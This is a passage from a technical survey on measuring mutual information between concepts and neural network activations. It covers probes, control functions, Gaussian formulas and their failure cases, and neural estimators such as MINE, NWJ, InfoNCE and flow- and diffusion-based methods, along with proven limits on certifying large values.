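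The Gaussian probe nevertheless tended to be more accurate than the paper's new probes. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that this accuracy came with poor calibration, and that some coordinates do not fit the Gaussian assumption.

Calibrating the probe on a separate split should prevent most negative estimates. If the activations don't help predict a yes/no concept, the best multiplier for the log-odds is close to zero, which makes every prediction roughly 50%. For a balanced concept, the estimate is then about zero.

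### When a logistic probe reaches the true value

In the two-cluster example, an ordinary logistic probe can close the gap completely. Since the two clusters are equally common, the log-odds of "yes" are the logarithm of the ratio of their densities:

ln [ e^(−(h − m)²/2) / e^(−(h + m)²/2) ] = 2mh

The squared terms cancel, so the true log-odds are linear in h. A logistic probe predicts log-odds of wh + b, so with w = 2m and b = 0 its predictions equal the true probabilities for every h. The KL divergence is then zero, so the bound equals the mutual information, which is 0.486 bits for m = 1.

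If training makes the probe overconfident, with a weight of 4 instead of 2, the bound drops to about 0.38 bits. But the score still distinguishes every value of h, so no information is lost, and halving the log-odds restores the full 0.486 bits. In more dimensions, the log-odds remain linear as long as both clusters have the same shape and spread. If the spreads differ, the log-odds include squared terms that a linear probe can't represent.

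A linear probe's lower bound is also close to the true information when the classes do not overlap. Choi and colleagues prove that if a linear score separates two equally common classes by a gap of at least d, the probe's error can be less than e^(−d) nats. A gap of 5 puts the error below 0.01 bits.

### The argument for the best-performing probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a large probe may learn the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this preference is a mistake if the goal is to measure mutual information, which depends only on the concept and the activations. Every probe gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true value, so the highest estimate is the closest, and deliberately choosing a weaker probe moves the estimate further below the true value.

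The lower bound holds even if the probe learns the task from its training labels. Once training ends, the probe's prediction for a new text depends only on that text's activations, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain information about the concept that the activations lack. If the probe recovers 0.4 bits about the concept on new texts, their activations carry at least 0.4 bits. Even a probe that memorizes each word's usual part of speech can use that knowledge only if the activations indicate which word is present.

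This reasoning is correct about whether information is present, but the worry about large probes is about how much of the computation the model has already done and how much remains for the probe.

Choi and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a speech model with 24 layers. A linear probe gave the lowest estimates of how much information the activations held about which word was spoken, a small neural network gave higher ones, and retraining all the later layers as part of the probe gave the highest. The linear probe's estimates peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In the later layers, the stronger probes recovered much of the information that the linear probe missed.

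The best probe is the one with the lowest log loss on new texts, and it need not be the largest. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using 600 training examples per subject area. Neural networks with one or two hidden layers were much worse calibrated than linear probes in every area. Regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small, also matters. Berta and colleagues show for logistic regression that the regularization strength that gives the best calibration differs from the one that best separates the classes, so they recommend comparing candidates by their log loss after recalibration.

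Trying many probes is harmless if they are compared on validation data. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, picked the one with the lowest validation loss and scored it on the test set. Choosing the probe by its test score would break the bound. With 50 equally good probes and independent errors of 0.03 bits, the best score would be about 0.07 bits too high on average.

Some later work measures a different quantity. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) calls the approach the "maximum information principle" and measures V-information instead, because mutual information doesn't account for how complex the relationship between the activations and the concept is.

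### Control functions and gain

A certified 3 bits about a word's part of speech may sound impressive until one learns that the word alone, without its sentence, gives almost as much. Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions to provide this comparison. A control function g removes something from the activations, such as all the context around a word, and the gain is the information lost as a result:

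gain = I(C; H) − I(C; g(H))

This equals the information that the activations add once g(H) is known. In practice, researchers train one probe on the activations and another on the control, then subtract the first probe's log loss from the second's, which cancels out the concept's entropy.

The true gain is never negative, but the estimate can err in either direction:

estimated gain = true gain + average KL of the control probe − average KL of the main probe

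The difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. A poor probe on the control makes the model look better than it is, so the control probe needs as much tuning as the probe on the activations.

In the 2020 comparison of BERT with fastText described earlier, fastText's fixed word vectors were the main control. On part of speech, BERT beat them in five of eleven languages, by at most 0.27 bits (in Korean), or 8.8% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most words are not very ambiguous, so part of speech is not a very informative test of how a model uses context.

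They also tested dependency labels, which give the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. BERT's lower bound was higher than the fastText baseline's in all eleven languages, with gains from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English. The paper describes the English gain as 12% more information, but that is a percentage of the labels' entropy, 4.48 bits. The lower bound rose from 3.48 bits with fastText to 4.03 with BERT, an increase of about 16% over the baseline.

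A second control shows how much the estimates depend on the probes. It gave each word its own vector, which the probe learned from scratch. In theory, this control contains at least as much information as fastText because it identifies every word, so BERT's gain over it should be no larger than its gain over fastText. On part of speech, the measured gain was larger in all eleven languages. In English, for example, it was 0.41 bits, compared with 0.16 over fastText. The probe had no useful vector for words missing from its training data, and the resulting errors inflated the gain.

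### At least this much

An estimate whose interval stays above zero shows that the activations contain information about the labels, for texts like those in the test set. A low estimate could mean either that the activations lack this information or that the probe could not find it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, show how much the bound can depend on the probe. They gave a vision model images of coloured shapes and asked how much its activations revealed about which of 64 possible objects were present. The set of objects present has an entropy of 39.9 bits. Their probes predicted the objects one at a time, each given the ones before it, and the researchers added up the log losses. From a single vector that summarises the image, a linear probe gave a lower bound of 5.7 bits, a quadratic probe 17.9 and a deep network 19.4. Someone who tried only the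 linear probe might have concluded that the vector held little information about the objects.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary vector encodes less than half of the information because they assume that their deep network came close to the true value. The bound alone supports only the claim that the vector encodes at least 48.5%, and a better probe could raise that figure.

More data cannot remove this limitation. In one case, every label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the activations, so the mutual information is zero. In another, every activation vector has a fixed label, but the labels are assigned so irregularly that knowing one vector's label doesn't help predict its neighbours' labels. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If no vector occurs twice, datasets from the two cases look the same at any size, so a procedure that gives an upper limit below 1 bit in the first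 case would also give one in the second, where it would be wrong.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a closely related result about the probability of a label given continuous inputs. A confidence interval for that probability that is valid for every possible distribution cannot become arbitrarily narrow as the sample grows, even if all the labels are coin tosses. An upper limit on the information therefore requires assumptions, for example about how smooth the rule is or what shape the activation clusters have.

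## Gaussian approximations: fast formulas and when they mislead

A probe has to be trained, and its score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. If we assume that the activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, we can instead calculate the mutual information with a formula that uses only means, variances and covariances, because these describe a Gaussian distribution completely. On real activations, the result can be too high or too low, sometimes by more than the concept's whole entropy.

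### From covariances to bits

Suppose that the concept is a number rather than a yes/no label, such as a toxicity score, and that C and H are jointly Gaussian. Let K be the covariance matrix of all their coordinates together, and K_C and K_H the covariance matrices of each on its own. Then

I(C; H) = ½ log₂ [ det K_C · det K_H / det K ]

The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the squared volume of the cloud of points. If C and H are unrelated, det K is the product of the other two determinants and the formula gives zero. As C follows H more closely, the joint cloud gets flatter and det K gets smaller.

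Canonical correlation analysis gives an equivalent form. It finds the weighted sum of C's coordinates and the weighted sum of H's coordinates that correlate most strongly, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Invertible linear maps of C and H leave the information unchanged and can reduce any jointly Gaussian pair to these correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, as Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, so

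I(C; H) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρⱼ²)

A concept that is a single number has only one canonical correlation. Its square is R², the share of the concept's variance that the best linear prediction explains:

I(C; H) = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.5 gives 0.5 bits, 0.75 gives 1 bit and 0.99 gives 3.32 bits. The formula has no upper limit because a continuous variable can carry any amount of information.

### One Gaussian per class

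A yes/no label is not Gaussian, so researchers often fit a separate Gaussian to the activations of each class. The information is then the entropy of all the activations minus the average entropy within a class:

I(C; H) = h(H) − Σ p(c) h(H | c)

Here h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Within a class it is ½ log₂ det(2πe K_c), where K_c is the covariance matrix of that class. The activations as a whole are then a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no closed formula. *Estimating information in time-varying signals* (Cepeda-Humerez, Ruess and Tkačik, 2019), a paper on signalling in cells, estimates this entropy by drawing random samples from the fitted mixture. A quicker, "moment-matched" version treats the mixture as one large Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If the classes share a covariance matrix, this version again gives −½ log₂(1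 − R²), with the label coded as 0 or 1.

Bayes' rule also turns the fitted Gaussians into a probe, which predicts

q(c | h) = p(c) N(h; μ_c, K_c) / Σ p(c′) N(h; μ_c′, K_c′)

where N is the Gaussian density and μ_c is the mean of class c. The formulas above give the information that would be present if the fitted Gaussians were correct. The probe's held-out log loss gives a lower bound on average, as for any other probe, even if the Gaussians are wrong.

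### Finding the neurons that carry a concept

Speed matters most when someone wants to know which of a layer's coordinates carry the concept. A common greedy approach is to find the best single coordinate, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, each candidate set needs its own training run, which means about 38,000 runs to choose 50 of the 768 coordinates in BERT. With Gaussians, one fit is enough, because a researcher can score any subset by deleting the other coordinates from the means and the matching rows and columns from the covariance matrices.

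Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used this property in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* to study grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. They fitted one Gaussian per value of each property, chose coordinates by their log loss on validation data and measured the information on a test set. About 35 coordinates of multilingual BERT held most of the information they could find about a property, compared with about 10 for fastText. For English, two BERT coordinates largely separated past from present tense.

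In Latin, the probe was right slightly over 65% of the time, but the estimated information was roughly zero because always guessing the most common value would have scored about 65% too.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the activations are unlikely to be Gaussian. Adding coordinates cannot reduce the true information, but their estimates started to fall beyond a certain number of coordinates. They therefore reported, for each set of coordinates, the highest estimate from any subset. The levelling-off at 35 coordinates may partly reflect a worsening Gaussian fit.

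The latent-variable probes of Stańczak and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption. They are linear probes trained with random subsets of coordinates switched off, so that one set of weights works for any subset. One version keeps or drops each coordinate independently, and the other, called conditional Poisson, draws the size of the subset first. The conditional Poisson probe outperformed the Gaussian probe described earlier, whose estimates turned sharply negative, in half of the comparisons on random subsets of 10 coordinates, 70% with 100 coordinates and 99% with 250.

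On six properties, the conditional Poisson probe, which shares weights across subsets, recovered 21% of the labels' entropy from 50 random coordinates, while a probe retrained for each subset recovered 36%. But retraining took several hours for a single property, and the Gaussian probe and the faster of the two latent-variable probes took only minutes or seconds. The Gaussian probe remains a sensible choice for a handful of coordinates. In greedy selection, it gave slightly higher lower bounds than the newer probes with few coordinates.

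### Three wrong readings

The log-determinant formula, or equivalently −½ log₂(1 − R²), gives these results in cases where the true information is known:

| Case | Formula | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, m = 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.486 bits |
| Two clusters, m = 3 | 1.66 bits | 0.994 bits |
| Exclusive-or of two coordinates | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unrelated concept, 4,000 coordinates, 5,000 texts | about 1.16 bits | 0 bits |

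**More than one bit about a yes/no question.** In the two-cluster example, the label accounts for m² of the activation's variance and the noise for 1. That makes R² = m²/(m² + 1), and the formula becomes

½ log₂(1 + m²)

With m = 3, the formula gives ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, although a balanced yes/no concept contains only 1 bit. The estimate passes 1 bit at m = 1.73 and keeps growing as the clusters move apart. The formula is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, which is the most information that any signal of power m² can carry through the noise. Only a Gaussian signal reaches that maximum, so a yes/no signal always carries less.

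The noise within each cluster is Gaussian here, so the error comes entirely from replacing the two-cluster distribution with a single Gaussian. The error equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.014 bits for m = 1 and 0.667 bits for m = 3. It is small at m = 1 because the clusters merge into one hump, which a single Gaussian fits well. Fitting one Gaussian per class and computing the mixture's entropy by sampling would give the right answer for both values of m, apart from sampling error.

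The exclusive-or of two conditions is true when exactly one of them holds. Suppose two coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept holds when they differ. Together they determine the concept, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But knowing only one does not change the probability that the concept holds, so each coordinate has zero covariance with the label. R² is therefore zero, and the Gaussian formula gives zero bits.

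This is layer A from the earlier example of four texts at the corners of a square. For layer B, which a linear rule can read, R² is 1 and the formula gives infinity, although both layers carry 1 bit. R² measures how well a linear reader can predict the concept, so it is a case of V-information. The formula converts it into bits of mutual information only under the Gaussian assumption.

Fitting one Gaussian per class solves this problem. The two classes have the same mean, but the coordinates correlate positively in one and negatively in the other, so the fitted Gaussians form thin ellipses along opposite diagonals. With a little noise around each corner, a probe based on these Gaussians would certify almost the full bit on held-out texts. The method fails if there are three coordinates and the concept depends on whether an odd number of them are positive. Both classes then have the same mean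 and covariance, so the fitted Gaussians are identical and the estimate is again zero.

Suppose the concept is a continuous score unrelated to the activations, and the sample has 5,000 texts, each with 4,000 activation coordinates. A linear regression with 4,000 weights will fit much of the noise. On average it explains 4,000/4,999 of the score's variance in the sample, so R² is about 0.80 and the Gaussian formula gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, although the true value is zero.

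Repeating the measurement on new texts would not expose the mistake. If the score is Gaussian, the standard deviation of R² across samples is only 0.008, so nearly every run would give between 1.1 and 1.2 bits. The error grows with fewer texts. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado, 2024) shows that the sample canonical correlations all equal 1 once there are as many coordinates as texts, in which case the formula gives infinity. Reducing the error to 0.01 bits with 4,000 coordinates would take about 290,000 texts.

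### Why the formula is not a bound in either direction

More data would cure the last failure but not the other two. To see why, let G stand for non-Gaussianity, the KL divergence from a distribution to the Gaussian with the same means and covariances. For continuous variables, Butakov and colleagues prove that

I(C; H) = Gaussian formula + G(C, H) − G(C) − G(H)

*Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry* (Cardoso, 2022) derives the same relation geometrically for individual variables. G(C, H) measures everything about the joint distribution that covariances miss, and it raises the true information above the formula's value, as in the exclusive-or case. G(C) and G(H) measure how far each variable is from Gaussian on its own, and they lower the true information below the formula's value, as they do for the two clusters. (A yes/no label is not continuous, but adding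 a tiny amount of noise makes it so and hardly changes the information.) Without knowing the distributions, we can't tell which effect is larger.

A high correlation does not guarantee high mutual information either. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrects a 2004 claim by Grassberger and others that covariances alone imply a lower bound. In the counterexample, two variables both equal 1 most of the time and are otherwise independent and close to zero. If the exceptions make up 1% of cases and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.99. The formula then gives 2.83 bits, but the true information is at most 0.081 bits, the entropy of whether a case is an exception. Foster and Grassberger consider this unlikely in real applications "except for outliers", so anyone using the formula should check whether a few unusual texts produce most of the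 correlation.

The formula is a lower bound on the mutual information when the concept's distribution is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the activations. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) gives such a bound when one of the two variables is normal. In the identity above, G(C) is zero for a Gaussian concept, and G(C, H) is at least as large as G(H) because ignoring one variable cannot increase a KL divergence. The guarantee applies to the true covariances and does not prevent overfitting when they are estimated from data, which is why the third failure occurs even with a perfectly Gaussian concept.

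### Remedies and what they cost

**Held-out scoring** keeps noise from being counted as information. If the researcher in the third example fits the regression on 5,000 texts and tests it on new ones, the mean squared error is about five times the concept's variance. R² is then about −4, and the formula gives −1.16 bits, the earlier figure with its sign reversed. A negative figure is harmless because nobody would mistake it for evidence. But held-out scoring does not fix the formula. With m = 3, a held-out R² still gives 1.66 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for a yes/no concept. For such concepts, it is safer to turn the fitted Gaussians into a probe and use its held-out log loss.

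Cepeda-Humerez and colleagues used a similar method. They warn that their Gaussian formula is not guaranteed to give an upper or lower bound on the true information, and instead use the fitted Gaussians to guess the class of each held-out case. The information between the guesses and the true classes is a lower bound by the data processing inequality. However, it ignores the probe's confidence, so it loses information just as keeping only the sign of h did in the two-cluster example.

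**Shrinkage** pulls the estimated covariances towards a simpler matrix. The ridge method that Wells and colleagues describe replaces K_H with (1 − c)K_H + cI, where I is the identity matrix and c lies between 0 and 1. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used a prior that pulls each class's covariance matrix towards a diagonal one. Both methods keep determinants above zero when there are more coordinates than texts. However, shrinkage adds a setting to choose, and too much of it hides real correlations. Wells and colleagues found in simulations that cross-validation usually chose a value of c close to the best one. They also found that regularised methods recovered strong correlations more reliably than the directions behind them, so more caution is needed when listing the neurons that carry a concept than when reporting the total.

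**Dimension reduction** addresses the same problem by keeping fewer coordinates. If the researcher keeps 50 of the 4,000 coordinates without looking at the labels, the expected in-sample error falls from 1.16 bits to 0.007, but the discarded coordinates may have encoded the concept. Choosing the 50 that correlate best with the concept reduces that loss but brings back some of the error. In pure noise with independent coordinates, the in-sample formula would then give about 0.06 bits. The researcher therefore has to choose the coordinates using different texts from those used for scoring.

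**Rank transforms** handle variables whose individual distributions are not Gaussian. They replace each value of a variable with the Gaussian value of the same rank, which leaves the mutual information unchanged because it preserves the order. *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (2016) recommends this step because it turns the Gaussian formula into a lower bound. That bound can be very loose. *Nonparanormal Information Estimation* (2017) points out that the method treats a variable and its square plus independent noise as unrelated.

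A yes/no label has too many ties to rank, so Foster and Grassberger suggest breaking the ties with small random noise. For a balanced concept, this produces a Gaussian variable whose sign is the label. The formula is then a valid lower bound, but it gives only 0.28 bits for m = 1 and 0.61 bits for m = 3. Even when the activations completely determine the label, a linear prediction explains at most 2/π of this variable's variance, so the bound never exceeds 0.73 bits.

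**Local Gaussian fits** use many bell curves instead of one. In *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015) fit a Gaussian around each sample, giving nearby samples more weight, to estimate the density there. They prove that the average error vanishes as the sample grows. With 2,500 pairs of numbers, the method measured strong relationships better than three older estimators, but still did poorly when the relationship was very wiggly. Each fit is a separate optimisation, and the user must choose the neighbourhood's width. In the 2,560 dimensions of a Gemma 3 4B layer, each text would need about 3.3 million numbers for its own mean and covariance matrix. Gao and colleagues left tests in higher dimensions to future work.

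**Normalizing flows** are neural networks that compute an invertible function, so they can reshape a distribution without losing information. Butakov and colleagues train one flow on each variable, aiming to make the transformed pair jointly Gaussian. They then apply the canonical correlation formula. The error is at most the KL divergence between the transformed pair and the Gaussian that matches it. In tests on synthetic images with 10,000 samples, the estimates stayed close to the known values. In principle, a flow could also solve the exclusive-or problem by moving the "yes" corners to one side of the square.

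The estimate is guaranteed to converge to the true value only for pairs that two separate flows can make exactly Gaussian, and there is no quick way to check this for real activations. The flows also need training, which removes much of the Gaussian formula's speed advantage. Yes/no concepts are again a problem, because no invertible function turns two values into a bell curve. A practical alternative is to train a flow that makes the activations roughly Gaussian within each class, convert the densities into probabilities with Bayes' rule, and score those probabilities by log loss on held-out texts, as with any other probe.

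## General-purpose mutual information estimators and their proven limits

Some estimators of mutual information need no Gaussian assumption. Most of them start from the definition of mutual information as a KL divergence, which compares real pairs of labels and activations with unrelated pairs:

I(C; H) = KL( p(c, h) ‖ p(c) p(h) )

Researchers get unrelated pairs by shuffling the labels, which pairs each text's activations with another text's label. If the concept is unrelated to the activations, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of pairs, and the divergence is zero. The estimators either count neighbouring samples, train a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, or model the distributions. The formulas below use natural logarithms and so give nats, but the results are in bits.

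### Counting neighbours

The best-known classical estimator is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each of N samples, it finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, where two samples are close only if both their concept values and their activations are close. It then counts the samples within that distance when only the concept matters (n_C) and when only the activations matter (n_H):

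I(C; H) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_C + 1) + ψ(n_H + 1) ]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. When the concept and the activations are strongly related, samples that are close in one are usually close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

Distances between yes/no labels are not informative, so Ross adapted the method for them in 2014. For each text, this version finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour with the same label, and then counts the texts with either label within that distance (m):

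I(C; H) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(N_c) + ψ(m) ]

N_c is the number of texts that share a given text's label. If the two classes are equally common and far apart, a text's nearest neighbours all have its label, so m = k and the formula gives ψ(N) − ψ(N/2), which is almost exactly 1 bit. If the label is unrelated to the activations, only about half of a text's neighbours share its label, so m is about 2k and the estimate is close to zero.

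These methods assume that the density hardly changes within a neighbourhood, which requires samples to be close together. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rough rule for how many samples this takes. If each coordinate has a range A and the distribution has details of size a, the number of samples must be much larger than A/a raised to the number of dimensions. Even with a ratio of 2, 40 dimensions would require far more than a trillion samples. KSG is therefore an option for a few neurons or directions, but not for a whole layer.

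### Critics that compare real and shuffled pairs

A critic is a neural network T(c, h) that scores a pair, ideally giving high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximise

MINE = average of T over real pairs − ln( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

With exact averages, this never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it when T is the logarithm of the density ratio p(c, h) / (p(c)p(h)). With a finite sample, it can exceed the mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that the logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, so MINE subtracts too little.

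NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm by using the inequality ln x ≤ x/e:

NWJ = average of T over real pairs − average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs

On data that the critic has not seen in training, this is a lower bound on average. However, its variance can be enormous. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that with a perfect critic and n shuffled pairs,

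variance of NWJ ≥ ( e^I − 1 ) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. The same limit holds for MINE when n is large.

Suppose a concept has 2²⁰ equally likely values (about a million) and the activations determine it completely, so the true information is 20 bits. The density ratio is 2²⁰ for a correct pair and zero for any other. Shuffling produces a correct pair about once in a million draws, so 1,000 shuffled pairs usually contain none, and NWJ with a perfect critic then gives 21.4 bits. About once in 1,000 runs, the sample contains a correct pair, and the estimate drops to about −1,490 bits. The estimates average to 20 bits over many runs, but a single estimate is of little use.

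SMILE, which Song and Ermon proposed as a remedy, limits how much any one shuffled pair can contribute:

SMILE = average of T over real pairs − ln( average of clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ) over shuffled pairs )

The clip function replaces values outside the range from e^−τ to e^τ with the nearest limit. A small τ reduces the variance but can increase the bias. On a test with 20-dimensional data, SMILE had nearly a hundredth of NWJ's variance with similar bias. But clipping means that SMILE is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, even with exact averages. In the 20-bit example, a perfect critic with τ = 5 gives 27.2 bits, because clipping caps the rare large values in the average that the formula subtracts.

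InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the variance problem by turning the comparison into a multiple-choice question. It takes a batch of K real pairs and asks the critic which of the K labels belongs to each activation vector:

InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^T(cᵢ, hᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(cⱼ, hᵢ) ) ]

The InfoNCE estimate equals ln K, where K is the batch size, minus the critic's log loss on the multiple-choice question. Log loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. The batch must be large when computing the estimate, even if the critic was trained on smaller batches. Poole and colleagues give the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on the mutual information.

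The table shows what these limits mean for different amounts of information.

| True information | Minimum standard deviation of NWJ (perfect critic, 1,000 shuffled pairs) | Smallest InfoNCE batch whose ceiling is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.05 bits | 2 |
| 10 bits | 1.5 bits | 1,024 |
| 20 bits | 47 bits | 1,048,576 |

### A correction to InfoNCE

InfoNCE can underestimate mutual information even when its ceiling is above the true value. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest possible value of InfoNCE is a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For any finite batch, this divergence is less than the mutual information unless both are zero.

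The shortfall is easy to calculate when the activations determine the concept completely. It arises because other texts in the batch sometimes have the same label as the text in question, and even a perfect critic cannot distinguish the matching labels. For a concept with four equally likely values, the true information is 2 bits, but a perfect critic scores 1.32 bits with a batch size of K = 4 and 1.97 with K = 64. These scores exceed the upper limits of 1.19 and 1.93 bits that Ryu and colleagues state for a true value of 2 bits, so their formula cannot be right in general. For a balanced yes/no concept and a batch of 256, a perfect critic scores 0.997 bits against a true value of 1 bit, so the error is negligible.

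InfoNCE also leaves part of the critic undetermined. The multiple-choice question depends only on how the scores of the K labels compare, so adding the same amount to all the scores for one activation vector changes nothing. The critic therefore need not learn the density ratio itself. Ryu and colleagues add batches in which no option is correct, together with a "none of these" answer, so that the critic has to learn the actual ratio. They then average its logarithm over real pairs.

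They tested this method, InfoNCE-anchor, on Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits, and film reviews represented by BERT's activations, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. With a batch of 64, ordinary InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed 6 bits. InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values more closely than the other estimators on all three kinds of data. But it is not a lower bound, because an overconfident critic can raise its average estimate above the true value.

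### Modelling the distributions

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves instead of learning to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. The simplest approach trains one model to predict the activations and another to predict them given the concept, then subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, recommend such a difference for measuring large amounts of information. Each log loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information.

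Flow-based estimators learn a smooth motion that turns one distribution into another. Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025), in *FMMI*, train a network v that gives the velocity of each point as a cloud of shuffled pairs moves to match the real pairs. Related variables fill less volume than unrelated ones, so the cloud has to contract on the way. The mutual information is the average contraction:

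I(C; H) = − average of div v

The divergence, div v, is the rate at which the cloud expands around a point, and the average is taken over points and times during the movement. This version needs continuous variables. A second version suits yes/no concepts because it moves only the activations, from their overall distribution to their distribution for a given label. The paper proves that the error shrinks as the sample grows, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension increases. In ten dimensions, halving the main term of the error bound takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

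Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE add noise to the data step by step and train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. The conditional version, MINDE-C, compares the score with and without the concept:

I(C; H) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² · average of ‖ s(hₜ, t | c) − s(hₜ, t) ‖² dt

Here hₜ is the activation vector after noise has been added up to time t, s is the score and g(t) is the strength of the noise. If the concept is unrelated to the activations, knowing the concept doesn't change the score, so the integral is zero. Even then, training errors can make the two learned scores differ, and because the formula squares the difference, these errors make the information estimate positive.

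### Why no method can certify a large value

McAllester and Stratos prove that InfoNCE's logarithmic ceiling also applies, in a slightly looser form, to every method that guarantees a lower bound without assumptions about the distribution. The proof is simplest for methods that compare a distribution p of real pairs with samples from a distribution q of shuffled pairs. Suppose a method's lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever p and q are.

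1. Define a new distribution q′ that usually draws from q, but draws from p with probability 1/N.
2. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under q′ as under p, so KL(p ‖ q′) is at most ln N.
3. In N draws from q′, the probability that none comes from p is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. In that case, the sample is no different from a sample from q.
4. Suppose the method gave a bound above ln N for more than 4% of samples from q. It would then do so for more than 1% of samples from q′, where any such bound is false. This contradicts the 99% guarantee.

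So the method can certify more than ln N nats at most 4% of the time, however large the true divergence between p and q is, and even if the method knows p exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states this limit for methods that have N samples from each distribution. In bits, the limit is log₂ N, so certifying 20 bits in this way takes about 2²⁰ samples, or about a million.

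A method could do better by using the fact that p and q are related, since shuffled pairs are made from real ones. McAllester and Stratos therefore prove a separate theorem for methods that receive N real pairs and may do anything with them. With at least 50 pairs, such a method's 99% lower bound is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. The proof rests on the birthday problem. The mutual information with a discrete variable cannot exceed that variable's entropy, so certifying a lot of information also certifies high entropy. But N draws from many more than N² equally likely values will probably contain no repeats, and the sample then gives no sign of how many more values there are. A method that certified much more than ln N² = 2 ln N would be wrong for some distribution that produces the same kind of sample.

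For 1,000 samples, this limit is 27 bits, so the general theorem does not rule out certifying 20 bits with far fewer than a million samples. But the limit still grows only logarithmically with sample size, so certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which claimed that the required sample size grows only polynomially. The proof applied a standard inequality to a variable instead of to its exponential. When this is corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially.

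These theorems apply only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. If researchers know the concept's entropy because they chose the labels, they can use the log loss of an ordinary probe to certify more mutual information than these limits allow.

### Which concepts reach the ceiling

A yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit, so these ceilings don't affect it. The variance is manageable too, since the minimum standard deviation of NWJ with 1,000 shuffled pairs is 0.05 bits. The main difficulties are the dimension of the activations and overfitting, since a critic can memorise its training labels just as a probe can.

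For a concept with few values, there is usually little reason to use a critic. An ordinary probe q(c | h) becomes a critic if we set T = ln q(c | h) − ln p(c). The average of e^T over shuffled pairs is then exactly 1, because the probe's probabilities sum to 1. This makes the troublesome second term of MINE zero, so the estimate is the concept's entropy minus the probe's log loss.

The ceilings do matter for richer targets. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an activation vector could reveal up to 17 bits about the identity of an earlier token, although real text has less entropy because some tokens are much more common than others. An InfoNCE batch needs 131,072 pairs to have a 17-bit ceiling, and the critic must score about 17 billion combinations. The set of objects in Huang and colleagues' images, described earlier, had an entropy of 39.9 bits, which would require a batch of about a trillion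 pairs. A complete description of a situation would often contain even more information.

Ozair and colleagues explain that the information shared by two successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene, but a critic can pick the right frame out of a batch using only a few of those objects. Training therefore does little to make the critic learn about the others. If someone used such a critic to measure how well a model represents a whole scene, the result could be about 8 bits whether the model tracked three objects or thirty.

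### No universal winner

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information. One set of tests used artificial distributions, some distorted with invertible maps that leave the information unchanged. The other used real images, paired so that they shared a known amount of information, for example because both showed the same digit.

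They conclude that "there is no universal winner". The table gives the errors for pairs of images from the same class, out of ten classes, where the true mutual information is 3.3 bits. MINDE-J is a version of MINDE that models both variables jointly. The first two columns use vectors from a network trained to extract features from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The third uses the raw pixels of handwritten digits.

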